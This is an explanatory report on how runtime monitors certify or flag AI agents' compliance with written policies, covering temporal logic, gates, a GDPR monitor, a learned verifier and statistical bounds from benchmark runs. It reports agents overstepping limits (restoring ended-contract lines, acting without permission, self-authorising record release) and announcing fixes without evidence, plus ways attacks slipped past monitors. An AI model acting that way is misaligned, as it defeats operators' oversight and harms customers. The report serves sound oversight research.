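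"Presumably" does not express a probability here. "No restoration" is presumably true from 10:00 until the agent restores the line, and the verdict would be the same for an agent that restores every line it can. Aceto and colleagues observe that such revocable verdicts cover every rule but guarantee only soundness, since some rules never receive a final verdict. A "presumably true" verdict therefore does not certify compliance. The "presumably false" verdicts are more useful because they list the duties still outstanding. At 10:06 the monitor could remind the agent that a diagnostic is due, while there is still time to run one, without recording a violation.

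A verdict can also remain open because records of past events are missing. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, design monitors for systems whose messages arrive late, out of order or not at all. The monitors mark each gap as unknown and calculate with three truth values, true, false and unknown. "False and unknown" is false, "true and unknown" is unknown, and "true or unknown" is true. Suppose the record of one November sale is missing. If the agent failed to check usage before one of the other sales, it broke the top-up rule for the month whatever the missing record contains. If it checked before all the other sales, the verdict is unknown. A single recorded speed test confirms that the agent met an obligation to run at least one diagnostic, however many other events are missing from the log.

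Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap in the record never overturns a verdict of true or false. A monitor can therefore report what the incomplete record already establishes and return to the unknown cases when late messages arrive. The guarantee does not cover errors in the record. If the phone's clock is two minutes slow, a monitor checking a five-minute deadline can reach a wrong verdict even from a complete record. Basin and colleagues warn that their verdicts may hold only for the timestamps the monitor received.

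The right response to an inconclusive result depends on its cause, so a monitor should report the cause along with the verdict. If a future event could settle the matter, the monitor should keep watching and name the event or the deadline. If a record is missing, it should name the record, as Zhao recommends, and check again when the record arrives. If no continuation of the run can settle the rule, watching won't help until the run ends, and the operator has to wait until then, choose a period for the rule, or reconsider the rule.

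### The limit set by the monitor's view

A monitor cannot confirm compliance if the trace lacks the relevant fact, even with more time and better logic. Let q(τ) be what the monitor can observe of a run τ. Without the phone's log, a customer who ran a speed test after the repair (run τ₁) and one who only glanced at the screen (run τ₂) can send the agent the same message. If the agent also behaves identically in both runs, then q(τ₁) = q(τ₂), even though only τ₁ complies with the diagnostic rule.

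The monitor's verdict is some function h of what it observes. Since q(τ₁) = q(τ₂), we have h(q(τ₁)) = h(q(τ₂)), so the monitor gives both runs the same verdict. That verdict is wrong for τ₂ if it is "met" and wrong for τ₁ if it is "violated", so no monitor with this view is right on both, however capable h is. Choosing at random does not help, because a monitor that reports "met" with probability p is right about τ₁ with probability p and about τ₂ with probability at most 1 − p. The monitor can avoid error only by reporting both runs as unresolved.

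Huang also proves the converse. If all runs that look the same to the monitor agree on whether the agent complied, then some function always gives the right verdict. It assigns to each observation the verdict that its runs share. The proof does not show that anyone can compute this function, but operators can use the result to check a monitor's design before they build it. If they can describe two runs with the same trace, one compliant and one not, they need another source of evidence, such as the phone's log. A better monitor may still estimate how often customers run the test before they write that everything works, but that estimate is not evidence that this customer ran it.

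A monitor may also be unable to check a rule even when the trace contains everything relevant. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies by what a monitor must examine to check them. Some depend only on the current call, some on data from earlier in the trace, and some on how long ago an earlier event happened. The top-up rule needs an earlier usage reading for the same line, and it would also need the time if the reading had to be less than a day old. The paper says structural monitoring cannot check policies about the meaning of free text. One such policy is "Explain the charge clearly before the sale", because the trace contains the words but a structural monitor cannot tell from the pattern of events whether they were clear. A person or a monitor built on a language model has to check it, and the soundness proofs above do not cover their judgement.

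### What a gate can enforce

*VIGIL* cites a classic result by Schneider that a monitor such as a gate, which follows an execution step by step, can enforce only safety properties. The restoration rule is one of them, but in its original form it looks forward, and a gate has to decide now, with no knowledge of the future. Huang therefore rewrites the rule to look back:

- Forward: G ∀ℓ (ended(ℓ) ⇒ G ¬restore(ℓ))
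- Backward: G ∀ℓ (restore(ℓ) ⇒ ¬O ended(ℓ))

Here ℓ stands for a line, ended(ℓ) means that a record has just shown that the line's contract has ended, and O means "now or at some earlier point". On a completed run the two formulas are equivalent, because both forbid restoring a line at or after the moment a record shows that its contract has ended. The gate applies the backward form to calls that the agent proposes, so it must store every such record, even after a long conversation has pushed the record out of the model's context.

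A working gate also makes an early certificate possible. Without a gate, the monitor cannot confirm "no restoration" during the call because a restoration could still happen. If every restoration has to pass through the gate and the gate refuses them all, the monitor can confirm the rule before the call ends. The evidence for this certificate comes more from the gate, including tests that no call can bypass it, than from the trace. The certificate shows only that the system did not restore the line, and the agent may still have tried several times.

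A gate cannot enforce obligations, because the system executes only calls that the agent proposes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) contains a lemma with the same consequence: if the empty trace does not comply with a specification, no trace does. "Run a diagnostic at some point" is therefore unusable as a specification under the paper's definition of compliance, since the empty trace violates it and running a speed test later would not repair the violation.

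An operator can sometimes get around this by attaching the obligation to an action that the agent wants to take. One constraint in *VIGIL* requires an agent to meet an obligation before it releases a piece of work. The phone company could likewise have the gate keep a case open until the log shows a diagnostic after the last repair. "A diagnostic must follow" then becomes "no closing without a diagnostic", which is a safety property. The agent could still abandon the case, or the customer could hang up, but the case would stay open for staff to find. To guarantee the diagnostic, the company would need software that starts it automatically after each repair.

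## How monitors of AI agents reach compliance verdicts

If no software starts the diagnostic automatically, a monitor has to notice when the agent hasn't run it. Such omissions are the most common failure in the *MANTRA* benchmark, whose manuals cover work such as cabin safety, airline bookings and telecom support. A language model reads a passage of a manual and writes a matching task and a list of checks on the agent's tool calls. A check can require a call, forbid one, or specify the order of two calls.

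Because the language model may write wrong checks, it also writes a second description of the same passage, stating when an agent may use each tool and what the tool changes. A logic solver then looks for sequences of up to 16 calls for which the checks and the second description give different results. If a sequence passes every check but violates the second description, a check may be missing. If the second description allows a sequence that fails just one check, that check may be too strict. The language model repairs whichever version seems wrong, and the solver searches again. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 remained after this process and a final inspection by the researchers.

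Of the 10,895 failed checks, 58% failed because a required call was missing. Another 18% also came from omissions, where a rule about order failed because the call it refers to never happened. Agents made the right calls in the wrong order in only 2%.

Most of the skipped calls were lookups. One retail task asked the agent to swap an item on an order. Qwen3.6 36B made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and did not change it. Two smaller models read the order and immediately changed it in all five attempts. Their runs failed both the checks for the missing lookups and the check that forbade the change. A monitor that had noticed the missing lookups could have stopped the change.

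Omissions are harder to notice when the result is correct. Bühler and colleagues call their checks of obligations conformance analyses and their checks of prohibitions safety analyses. Safety analyses raise alerts, but conformance analyses give scores because an agent can often do a task in several acceptable ways. Their score for following guidance is the share of a skill's files that the agent read, wrote or ran, where a skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that developers supply for a type of task.

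Three models each ran 77 tasks three times. In 17% of the cases where all three runs passed the benchmark's tests, the agent did not use the developers' guidance. In one task, the agent had to find made-up references in a bibliography. The skill's instructions were to look up each reference in several databases and then run a validation script. One model passed all the tests in all three runs without running that script, and never used more than 2 of the skill's 14 files. This is harmless if the developer only wants the right answer, but all three runs were violations if the procedure was mandatory.

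The safety analysis, which applies fixed rules to single events, detected four of five categories of attack and raised no alerts in 50 harmless runs. Monitoring did not significantly slow the agent. The conformance score is a weaker basis for a verdict because an agent can open a file of instructions without following them. A monitor needs a definite test of whether the agent met an obligation before it can certify compliance.

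### Rules over typed events

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* presents a monitor that checks compliance with four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. The monitor first turns each step of a conversation into one of six types of event: a user message, agent message, tool call, tool result, consent or erasure. It then labels each event with its purpose and the categories of personal data it contains, such as email addresses. A pattern-matching program finds the personal data in the text, and the purpose comes mainly from a table that assigns a purpose to each tool.

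Suppose a shop's agent is about to send a marketing email. The event is a tool call with the category "email" and the purpose "marketing". The monitor checks it against the consent rule:

∀i, c ∈ C(eᵢ), π ∈ Π(eᵢ): processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ π ∉ LegInt ⇒ ∃j < i: eⱼ = Consent(·, π, ⊤)

Here C(eᵢ) and Π(eᵢ) are the data categories and purposes of event eᵢ, and LegInt is the list of purposes that need no consent. If an event processes personal data for any other purpose, some earlier event must record consent to that purpose. Only the shop's consent mechanism can create this record, so a customer's message saying "I already consented yesterday" does not count. If no consent is on record, the monitor blocks the email and logs the rule, the event and the data concerned. For some other violations, the operator can set the monitor to remove the surplus data from a call and let the rest through.

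The same formula could support a certificate. When the rule holds because the customer consented, the certificate can cite the consent event eⱼ as evidence. When it holds because the event contained no personal data, the rule did not apply. The published monitor returns the same value in both cases, but a version that also certifies compliance would only have to record which part of the formula made it true. The erasure rule, which forbids any later disclosure of a person's data, is harder to certify because it is a prohibition.

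The researchers tested the monitor on shopping, airline, medical and banking agents. All four ran on GPT-4o mini and were instructed to carry out requests without refusing. Each agent faced 400 dialogues that tried to provoke a violation and 100 harmless ones. Without a monitor, some types of attack succeeded every time. With correct labels, the monitor stopped every violation and flagged none of the harmless dialogues. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that looks for personal data in single messages, let through nearly all the consent violations because it does not track whether the customer has consented.

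The perfect score mainly confirms that the program implements its formulas, because the test for a successful attack uses the same trace and policy as the monitor. In use, errors would come from the labels. Hiding each data category from the monitor with a probability of 10% made it miss up to 12% of the violations of a given type. At 50%, it missed up to 60%. Adding wrong categories at a rate of 10% made it flag up to 16% of the harmless dialogues, depending on the agent. The monitor's running time is negligible, with a median of 1.8 microseconds per event.

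The telecom agent's top-up rule suits this method well because the usage reading and the sale both contain the line number as a separate field. The monitor would not have to extract anything from free text, the step where the GDPR monitor is most likely to go wrong.

### A list of actions still owed

An agent that has forgotten an action needs a reminder rather than a block. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, describe a system for an in-car assistant that calculates the missing actions before each reply. One rule in the car's policy requires the assistant to close every window that is more than 20% open when it switches on the air conditioning. At the start of the conversation, a language model translates the rule into a form that a program can run:

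- Trigger: a call that switches on the air conditioning
- Reading: the position of each window
- Condition: position > 20
- Owed action: close that window

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The assistant drafts a single call to switch on the air conditioning. The program estimates the state of the car after that call and finds two windows over the limit. It then calculates

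owed = required − already done − in the draft

The assistant hasn't closed the two windows, and its draft doesn't include closing them, so both actions are still required. The program returns the draft with the two missing calls written out and the readings that justify them. Once the assistant adds the calls, the list of required actions is empty and the draft passes. The program also catches violations that the draft itself would cause. If the assistant had proposed opening all the windows to 50% with the air conditioning on, the list would have included closing them.

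If the assistant had never read the window positions, another check would have delayed the air conditioning until it did. This monitor can request missing evidence during the run, whereas one that reads only finished runs would have to leave such a case unresolved.

An empty list of violations does not certify compliance, because it can have several causes. No rule may cover the situation. The program may have been unable to validate the action in a translated rule, in which case the rule produces only advice, which a second language model can discard. A check that crashes also adds nothing to the list, so a crash looks like a pass. The designers chose this so that a faulty check could not block a good draft. Finally, if certain errors remain after the assistant has used its limited number of revisions, the published procedure calls for one last correction and releases the result without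 checking it again. To issue certificates, the program would have to report which rules it evaluated and which readings and actions satisfied each one.

The system competed in CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the drafts. It had three attempts at each of 30 hidden tasks. It solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with 20 for the organisers' baseline, but only 16 on all three attempts, compared with 15 for the baseline. These figures measure the assistant and its checks together, so they do not show how often a verdict was wrong.

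The assistant succeeded in 90% of attempts when it had to recognise that something was unavailable, but in only 50% when the request was ambiguous. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that a program can confirm that the assistant asked the driver a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

The checks also increased token use per attempt from the baseline's 82,000 to 362,000. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, a delay that a customer on a support line would notice.

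For the diagnostic rule, a speed test would go on the list when the phone's log showed a repair and stay there until the log showed a test. The agent cannot run the test itself, so it would next ask the customer to run it, but the request alone would not satisfy the rule.

### A learned verifier

Neither of these methods can judge whether an agent followed a rule such as "Explain the charge clearly before the sale". In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the VFM, to judge compliance with rules written in ordinary language. The model receives the conversation, the reply or action to be judged, and a list of yes/no questions, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" For each question, it returns probabilities for "yes", "no" and "not applicable".

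The VFM processes the conversation once and stores the result. It evaluates each question using the stored conversation but not the other questions, so adding a question cannot change the verdict on another. The model produces the three probabilities at the end of each question without writing out an answer. The version with four billion parameters checked a text of about 4,000 tokens against 1,000 criteria in 1.81 seconds on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

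This speed is useful because the lists of rules can be long. Pitis and colleagues estimate that more than 2,000 rules applied to a chatbot that New York City set up to advise businesses. Most of them would be irrelevant to any given enquiry, so "not applicable" would be by far the most common verdict.

The researchers trained the VFM on CriteriaBank, a collection of about 394,000 examples, each with a context, a text, a criterion and a verdict. Other language models assigned all the verdicts, which matched the majority of three human judges in 88.4% of a sample of 69 examples. The researchers then trained the VFM further for each test setting. It needed this second step to recognise when a rule didn't apply. Without it, the VFM almost never answered "not applicable" on a set of insurance calls, where that was the right answer to 140 of 417 questions.

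The table gives the results after this further training. DynaBench has 543 dialogues, each with about 14 written rules. Its row counts whole dialogues, while the other rows count individual criteria.

| Test | Flags that were correct | Violations flagged | Violations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations under three regulations | 83.8% | 87.4% | 5.6% |
| Invented conversations in two new fields, healthcare and payments | 76.7% | 73.0% | 11.1% |
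| Real insurance calls | 82.4% | 75.1% | 19.4% |
| DynaBench | 83.1% | 94.9% | 5.1% |

The insurance calls are the closest to real use. In 50 recorded calls about patients' insurance benefits, the criteria covered steps such as asking for a reference number. The VFM approved about 20% of the true violations, which would have falsely certified them as compliant, and missed roughly another 5% by answering "not applicable". GPT-5.4 found more of the violations (86.1%), but only 60.2% of its flags were correct.

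The VFM gave most of its false approvals a probability of at least 90%, so its confidence did not reveal them. If a person had reviewed the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts, the share of violating calls with at least one known violation would have risen only from 84.7% to 87.4%. To find every violating call, the reviewer would have had to check every call the VFM had not flagged.

The VFM is better at narrowing the search for broken rules. In every DynaBench dialogue with a violation, the broken rule was among the three that the VFM ranked as most suspicious. When the researchers passed those three rules to a larger model, the pair scored an F1 of 0.946. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations found. The larger model scored 0.922 when it judged all the rules itself, and the VFM alone scored 0.885. But each of these dialogues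 had exactly one broken rule, whereas most of the violating insurance calls had two or more. For those calls, a shortlist as long as the number of broken rules contained all the broken rules only about half the time. The shortlist can therefore show that a call broke a rule without establishing that the agent met the remaining criteria. Pitis and colleagues recommend using the VFM to monitor agents and refer cases to a stronger judge, but advise against using it alone to enforce rules.

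Its answer "not applicable" also merges two of the verdicts that a two-sided monitor has to separate. The model gives it both when a rule's precondition is absent and when the conversation does not contain enough evidence to decide. In the telecom case, "Did a diagnostic follow the repair?" would get the same answer if there had been no repair and if the record did not show what the customer did. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking about the precondition separately. For the diagnostic rule, the two answers would combine as follows:

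| Did a repair take place? | Did a diagnostic follow it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Not applicable |
| Cannot tell | Any answer | Unresolved |
| Yes | Yes | Met |
| Yes | No | Violated |
| Yes | Cannot tell | Unresolved |

A "no" of either kind is safe only if the record would have shown the event if it had happened. It is also uncertain how reliably the VFM would recognise when the answer is "cannot tell", because no test required it to distinguish those cases from ones where the rule does not apply. In the insurance calls and the invented conversations, every "not applicable" label meant that the rule did not apply, while in a further test on contracts it always meant that the document did not settle the question.

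People also find it hard to judge whether a rule applies. Three of the researchers labelled 75 examples from the invented conversations without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. Their most common answer differed from the benchmark's in 18 cases, and in 12 of those a person had chosen "not applicable" where the benchmark's answer was "no". Most of the disagreements disappeared once the labellers received a written description of when each rule applied. A company that wants its monitor to judge applicability reliably should therefore state in each rule when it applies.

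### Combining verdicts on several aspects

Checking a single rule may require more than one of these methods. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. An aircraft under the protective medical marking must not carry non-medical cargo across the front line. The agent obtains the marking, plans a lawful route, and amends the cargo list, whose free text now mentions ammunition. The crossing then breaks the rule, although no single call looks wrong. To detect the violation, a monitor has to track the aircraft's position, keep a record that the marking is still in force, and interpret the text of the cargo list.

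The researchers use a separate monitor for each aspect: spatial, temporal and semantic. Each returns one of four values, ordered from best to worst:

satisfied ≺ presumably satisfied ≺ presumably violated ≺ violated

The combined verdict is the worst of the individual verdicts. "Presumably" in a verdict means that a heuristic, such as a keyword search, produced it. Bauer and colleagues instead use the word for verdicts that later events could overturn.

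Suppose the phone company requires its agent to check usage and explain the charge clearly before a sale. If an exact rule confirms that the agent checked usage and the VFM rates the explanation as clear, the combined verdict is "presumably satisfied". A certificate that left out "presumably" would present the VFM's estimate as an established fact.

In the evacuation rule, the aircraft's position only determines whether the rule applies. As long as the aircraft is on its own side of the line, the rule returns "satisfied", which is another case of vacuous satisfaction. To support certificates, the scheme would need two more values: "not applicable" when the condition is known to be false, and "unresolved" when a monitor lacks the information to judge. "Unresolved" would rank between the two satisfied values and the two violated ones. A definite violation would then still decide the result,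 as in the three-valued logic of Basin and colleagues, and missing evidence would prevent a certificate.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the combination of three monitors on nine attacks and nine harmless sequences in each of two military settings. Seven of the nine attacks succeeded against only one monitor, and three succeeded against the best pair. With all three monitors, one attack succeeded when the system refused only definite violations, and none succeeded when it also refused presumed ones. The system refused no harmless sequences. It also made no errors in 400 randomised scenarios per setting, which puts the miss rate below about 1.8% for attacks of the kinds tested. However, the researchers designed those attacks themselves, and an attacker could evade the keyword search by rephrasing the text. Checking an event took about 5 microseconds on average.

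The method covers only past events and the current state, so it cannot express a rule that a casualty must eventually reach a surgical facility or that a diagnostic must follow a repair.

Two further faults lay outside the formulas. Three tools could place a patient's record in a forbidden location without going through the spatial check. The agent could also authorise itself to release a record, and so satisfy the precondition on its own action. The researchers added a test that tries every tool able to place a record, and the monitor now accepts an authorisation only from someone other than the agent. A certificate for the restoration rule would need the same kind of test for every tool that can restore a line.

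### From written policy to checkable criteria

All these monitors check a translation of the written policy, and an error in the translation affects every verdict that follows. The solver in *MANTRA* compares two translations, so it can find contradictions between them but not mistakes that both contain or content that both omit. *MANTRA* reports no case in which the language model invented the same false requirement in both versions, but it does report several other faults, found by inspecting test cases that had passed.

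One rule could not be translated into a usable check. The cabin safety manual warns crews not to tell passengers about bomb threats, and the agent has a tool for making announcements. A check could forbid every announcement, which is too broad, or forbid a particular sentence, which the agent could get around by choosing other words. Judging compliance with this rule requires a monitor that can interpret the announcement, such as the VFM.

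Other checks were too literal. One required an exact delivery address, so an agent that wrote "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" would have failed. Another required city names where the booking tool needed airport codes. A third accepted only cookies as the high-glucose food for a patient with diabetes, because the language model had been given only part of a manual. That part said the patient needs insulin or a food high in glucose, "for example, Cookies", but a list elsewhere in the manual included yogurt and cake. All of these checks would have wrongly flagged compliant agents, and the solver could not detect a contradiction between any of them and the second description.

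The best wording also depends on the monitor. For DynaBench, GPT-5.4 turned each rule into one or more simple questions (1.52 on average). An earlier version of the VFM had an F1 score of 0.850 with these questions, up from 0.727 with whole rules. For the larger model that served as second judge, the questions lowered F1 from 0.922 to 0.807, mostly because it missed more violations. A company that changes its monitor therefore has to test the translation again, even if the policy is the same.

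How the agent's run is translated into events can also change the verdict. In *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an agent reserves a resource and then delegates work on it to a second agent. A rule forbids reserving a resource twice without releasing it in between. The log may record the first agent's release before the second agent starts or after it finishes. Both are reasonable descriptions of the same run, but only one satisfies the rule. The five-minute version of the diagnostic rule is similarly ambiguous, because the five minutes could start when the customer makes the repair or when the agent learns of it. A test six minutes after the repair might be late under the first reading but on time under the second.

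An event that the designers left out of the log cannot affect the verdict. Barke and Murali give the example of a rule that an agent must answer certain emails after reading them. If the log records only reading and sending, an agent that leaks a password between the two still satisfies the rule. A certificate of compliance would still be correct, because it covers only the rule as written.

The GDPR monitor's rules were written in three formal languages, and the versions agreed on every trace compared. This shows that all three implement the same reading of the law, but not that this reading is correct. In a separate test, a language model was given the text of the law and asked to judge 251 violations. It agreed with 88% of them, but with only 71% of the consent violations, because it was debatable when a support contact requires consent. A certificate should therefore identify both the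 translated rule and the sentence of the policy, so that a reviewer can compare them.

Tests on compliant runs are as important as tests on violations. In the evacuation system, one part of the program stored permissions under a partner's name, while another looked for them under the partner's release domain. The handwritten attack never obtained a permission, so the system refused it and the fault went unnoticed. When the researchers generated harmless scenarios in which the agent did have permission, the system refused all 33.

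## How much a clean record proves

A monitor with well-tested rules will still report nothing on many runs. How far an operator can rely on those runs depends on what the monitor looked for, how many of the cases were relevant, and how often it misses a violation. Huang's study of the telecom agent has data on all three.

### 456 telecom runs

Huang used 456 recorded runs distributed with τ²-Bench, covering 114 tasks with four attempts each. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. Human auditors checked the twenty rules and repaired two. A program then determined, for each rule in each run, whether the rule applied and whether the agent broke it. A second program, written separately from the same rule texts, gave the same 9,120 answers, but any misreading of the policy in those texts would affect both programs.

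| Rule | Runs where it applied | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration after an ended-contract record | 32 | 30 |
| Diagnostic after a repair to the phone | 435 | 23 |
| Usage reading before a sale of extra data | 181 | 0 |
| Check of the SIM card after reseating it | 218 | 118 |
| At most one tool call per message | 456 | 0 |
| No text and tool call in the same message | 456 | 452 |

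The agent almost always broke the restoration rule when it had the chance, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes.

Huang started with the benchmark's own score and added other methods one at a time, counting the runs that at least one method had flagged.

| Method added | Runs it flagged | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 |
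| Support checker | 117 | 401 |
| Statistical monitor | 183 | 407 |

The rule checker's count leaves out the rule against combining text and a tool call, which the agent broke in nearly every run. The support checker tests whether the agent had grounds for what it did. For example, before the agent announces that a fault is fixed, a diagnostic should have come back healthy after its last change. In 112 runs the agent announced a fix without that result. The support checker also flagged the sale of a gigabyte of data to a customer who had plenty left, although the sale broke none of the rules. The statistical monitor, trained on the benchmark's scores, predicts partway through a run whether the task will fail.

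Each method flagged some runs that all the others passed: 95 for the rule checker, 7 for the benchmark score, 6 for the statistical monitor and 5 for the support checker. The monitor and the benchmark agreed on 161 failed runs, compared with about 93 expected by chance. This does not confirm the benchmark's scores, because the monitor was trained on them. For the same reason, the monitor shared their blind spot for forbidden restorations and detected none of the 30.

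### The 49 unflagged runs

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but an operator could not report them as compliant. The agent combined text with a tool call, which the policy forbids, in all but four of the 456 runs, so it broke the policy in at least 45 of these 49. Leaving this rule out of the count was sensible because including it would have hidden the differences between the methods, but a reader who saw only the total would not know it was missing.

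The count could omit other failures because no method checks for them. The twenty rules are one reading of the policy, and Huang does not present them as complete. None of the methods would detect an attempt to mislead the agent with true but carefully selected facts. A further method might flag some of the 49 runs, but the absence of a flag on the rest would be evidence only about the failures that method was built to detect.

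The rule checker can still certify compliance with individual rules. The trace contains all the agent's messages, so the checker can certify that the agent never made more than one tool call per message in these runs. It can also certify compliance with the top-up rule wherever the agent sold extra data.

### Task success and rule violations

By the rule checker's count, 160 of the 225 runs that the benchmark scored as successes broke at least one of the nineteen rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not audit the whole policy. The paper identifies 17 runs, out of 1,368 in the benchmark's retail section, in which the agent accessed product information before authenticating the customer, and the benchmark gave 13 of them full marks.

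Reviews of other runs found the same pattern. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect τ²-Bench scores contained a procedural violation, such as doing arithmetic in the text instead of using the required calculator. A language model can be wrong about such violations, so *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviewed all 32 GPT-5 airline runs that the benchmark had passed and a language-model judge had flagged. It upheld 30 of the flags.

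Newer models have the problem too. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. For instance, the agent may have to find out which insurer pays for a walker and get the patient's consent before sharing records. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but in 254 of those (28%) they broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

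A low rate of task failure therefore does not imply a low rate of violations. Let F be the event that a run fails its task, V the event that the agent breaks a rule, and B the event that the agent breaks a rule but completes the task. Every run with a violation either fails or succeeds, so

Pr(V) = Pr(V and F) + Pr(B) ≤ Pr(F) + Pr(B).

For Claude Opus 5, Pr(F) was 18.4% and Pr(B) was 29.1%, so the violation rate could not exceed 47.5%. The failure rate alone would have given no useful limit, because an agent could complete every task and break a rule each time, making Pr(F) zero and Pr(V) one.

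The only remedy is to measure violations among the successful runs. Suppose one test shows with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most 5% of its tasks, and an audit shows with 95% confidence that at most 3% of all runs succeed but break a rule. Together, they show with at least 90% confidence that the violation rate is at most 8%, because each result has a 5% chance of being wrong.

### A ledger of claims

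Huang proposes a ledger that keeps different kinds of evidence apart. Each entry names a rule, the system it covers, the condition under which the rule applies, and the standard of proof for the claim:

- An exact claim states that the rule holds in every run of the system, under listed assumptions.
- A suite claim states that the rule applied in at least a set number of runs in a named test collection and that none of them violated it. Huang sets this number at one.
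- A risk claim states that the probability of a violation is below a given limit, with a given confidence, for a named mix of cases.

Each claim in the ledger then gets one of three statuses. It is established if the evidence meets the standard for that claim. It is addressed but not established if the evidence falls short, though the operator has a method that could support the claim, and unaddressed if the operator has no such method.

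| Claim | Standard | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage reading before every sale | Suite | Established | 181 applicable runs, no violations |
| No restoration after an ended-contract record | Suite | Addressed, not established | 30 violations |
| The same rule, for an agent behind a gate | Exact | Established under assumptions | The gate refuses every such call |
| No restoration of a line whose contract has actually ended | Exact | Unaddressed | No method reads the true state of the contract |
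| Probability of breaking any rule is below a set limit | Risk | Unaddressed | Nobody has measured violations in successful runs for a defined mix of cases |

The restoration rule appears three times, each with a different status. When Huang replayed the 30 recorded violations, the gate refused all of them, which supports an exact claim about an agent behind that gate. The claim does not apply to the original agent. The operator also cannot combine it with the original agent's clean results on other rules to certify the gated agent, because a conversation may go differently once the gate has refused a call.

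Seven of the twenty rules met the suite standard, and the other thirteen had at least one violation. The standard is easy to meet, because a rule that applied in only one run would pass if that run had no violation. That rule would get the same status as the rule of one tool call per message, which was followed in all 456 runs. A claim about risk has to take into account the number of runs in which the rule applied.

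### An upper bound from clean cases

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a proportion π of the cases where it applies, and that the outcome of one case does not affect another. The chance of n clean cases in a row is then (1 − π)ⁿ. The higher the violation rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

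This value is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. (It does not follow that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That calculation would also need an assumption about how likely different rates were beforehand.)

Medical researchers use the same formula. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For more than about 30 cases, the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons when some were claiming that their operations had no complications.

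The telecom agent never made more than one tool call in a message. Huang counts the 114 tasks as the independent cases, which gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/114), or 2.6%. Counting all 456 runs would lower the bound to about 0.66%, but that is too low because the agent faces the same problem in all four attempts at a task. If it complies on the first attempt, it will probably comply on the others, so they add less evidence than three new problems would.

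By the same formula, bounding the violation rate at 10% takes 29 clean cases, bounding it at 1% takes 299, and bounding it at 0.1% takes 2,995. To be safe, an operator who wants the 1% bound should use 299 different tasks rather than run 75 tasks four times.

Repeated attempts may still add some evidence. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.48, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they always agreed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the usual correction for m attempts per task with correlation ρ:

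effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.48, the 456 telecom runs would count as about 187 independent cases, and the bound would be roughly 1.6%. Kaur cautions that the correction is an approximation, and a correlation between scores on office tasks may not hold for rule violations by a telecom agent. Until somebody measures the correlation for the rule being checked, it is safer to count each task once.

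Even different tasks may not be independent. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that tasks within one application share screens and navigation steps, so an agent tends to succeed or fail on them together, and error margins that ignore this are much too narrow. If many of the 114 telecom tasks involve similar faults, the true bound is above 2.6%. Similarly, Kaur counts a hundred messages from a tester trying to provoke violations as one trial if the tester adapts each message to the last reply.

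A clean record is also stronger evidence about common violations than rare ones. Kaur's method lets us compare how likely the record would be under two possible violation rates. A run of 114 independent clean cases is about 475 times less likely if the rate is 10% than if it is 5%, so it is strong evidence against the higher rate. It is only 1.8 times less likely at 1% than at 0.5%, so it barely helps distinguish those rates. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare violations, no test collection of practical size is enough, and the assurance has to come from another kind of evidence. For a prohibition like the restoration rule, a gate could provide that assurance.

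### Which cases count

Only runs in which the rule applied belong in n. If the agent had complied in all 32 runs that involved an ended-contract record, the upper bound on its violation rate would have been 8.9%, even if all the runs were independent. If those runs came from eight tasks with four attempts each, the bound would have been 31%. The other 424 runs would not have lowered either figure.

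The same choice affects the violation rate. The agent broke the restoration rule in 6.6% of all runs but in 94% of the runs where the rule applied. An operator could truthfully report that 93% of calls contained no forbidden restoration, even though the agent broke the rule at nearly every opportunity.

The top-up rule has a better record, with no violations in 181 applicable runs. Each task had four attempts, so these runs must come from at least 46 tasks. The bound would be 6.3% with exactly 46 tasks and would fall towards 2.6% if more of the 114 tasks involved a sale.

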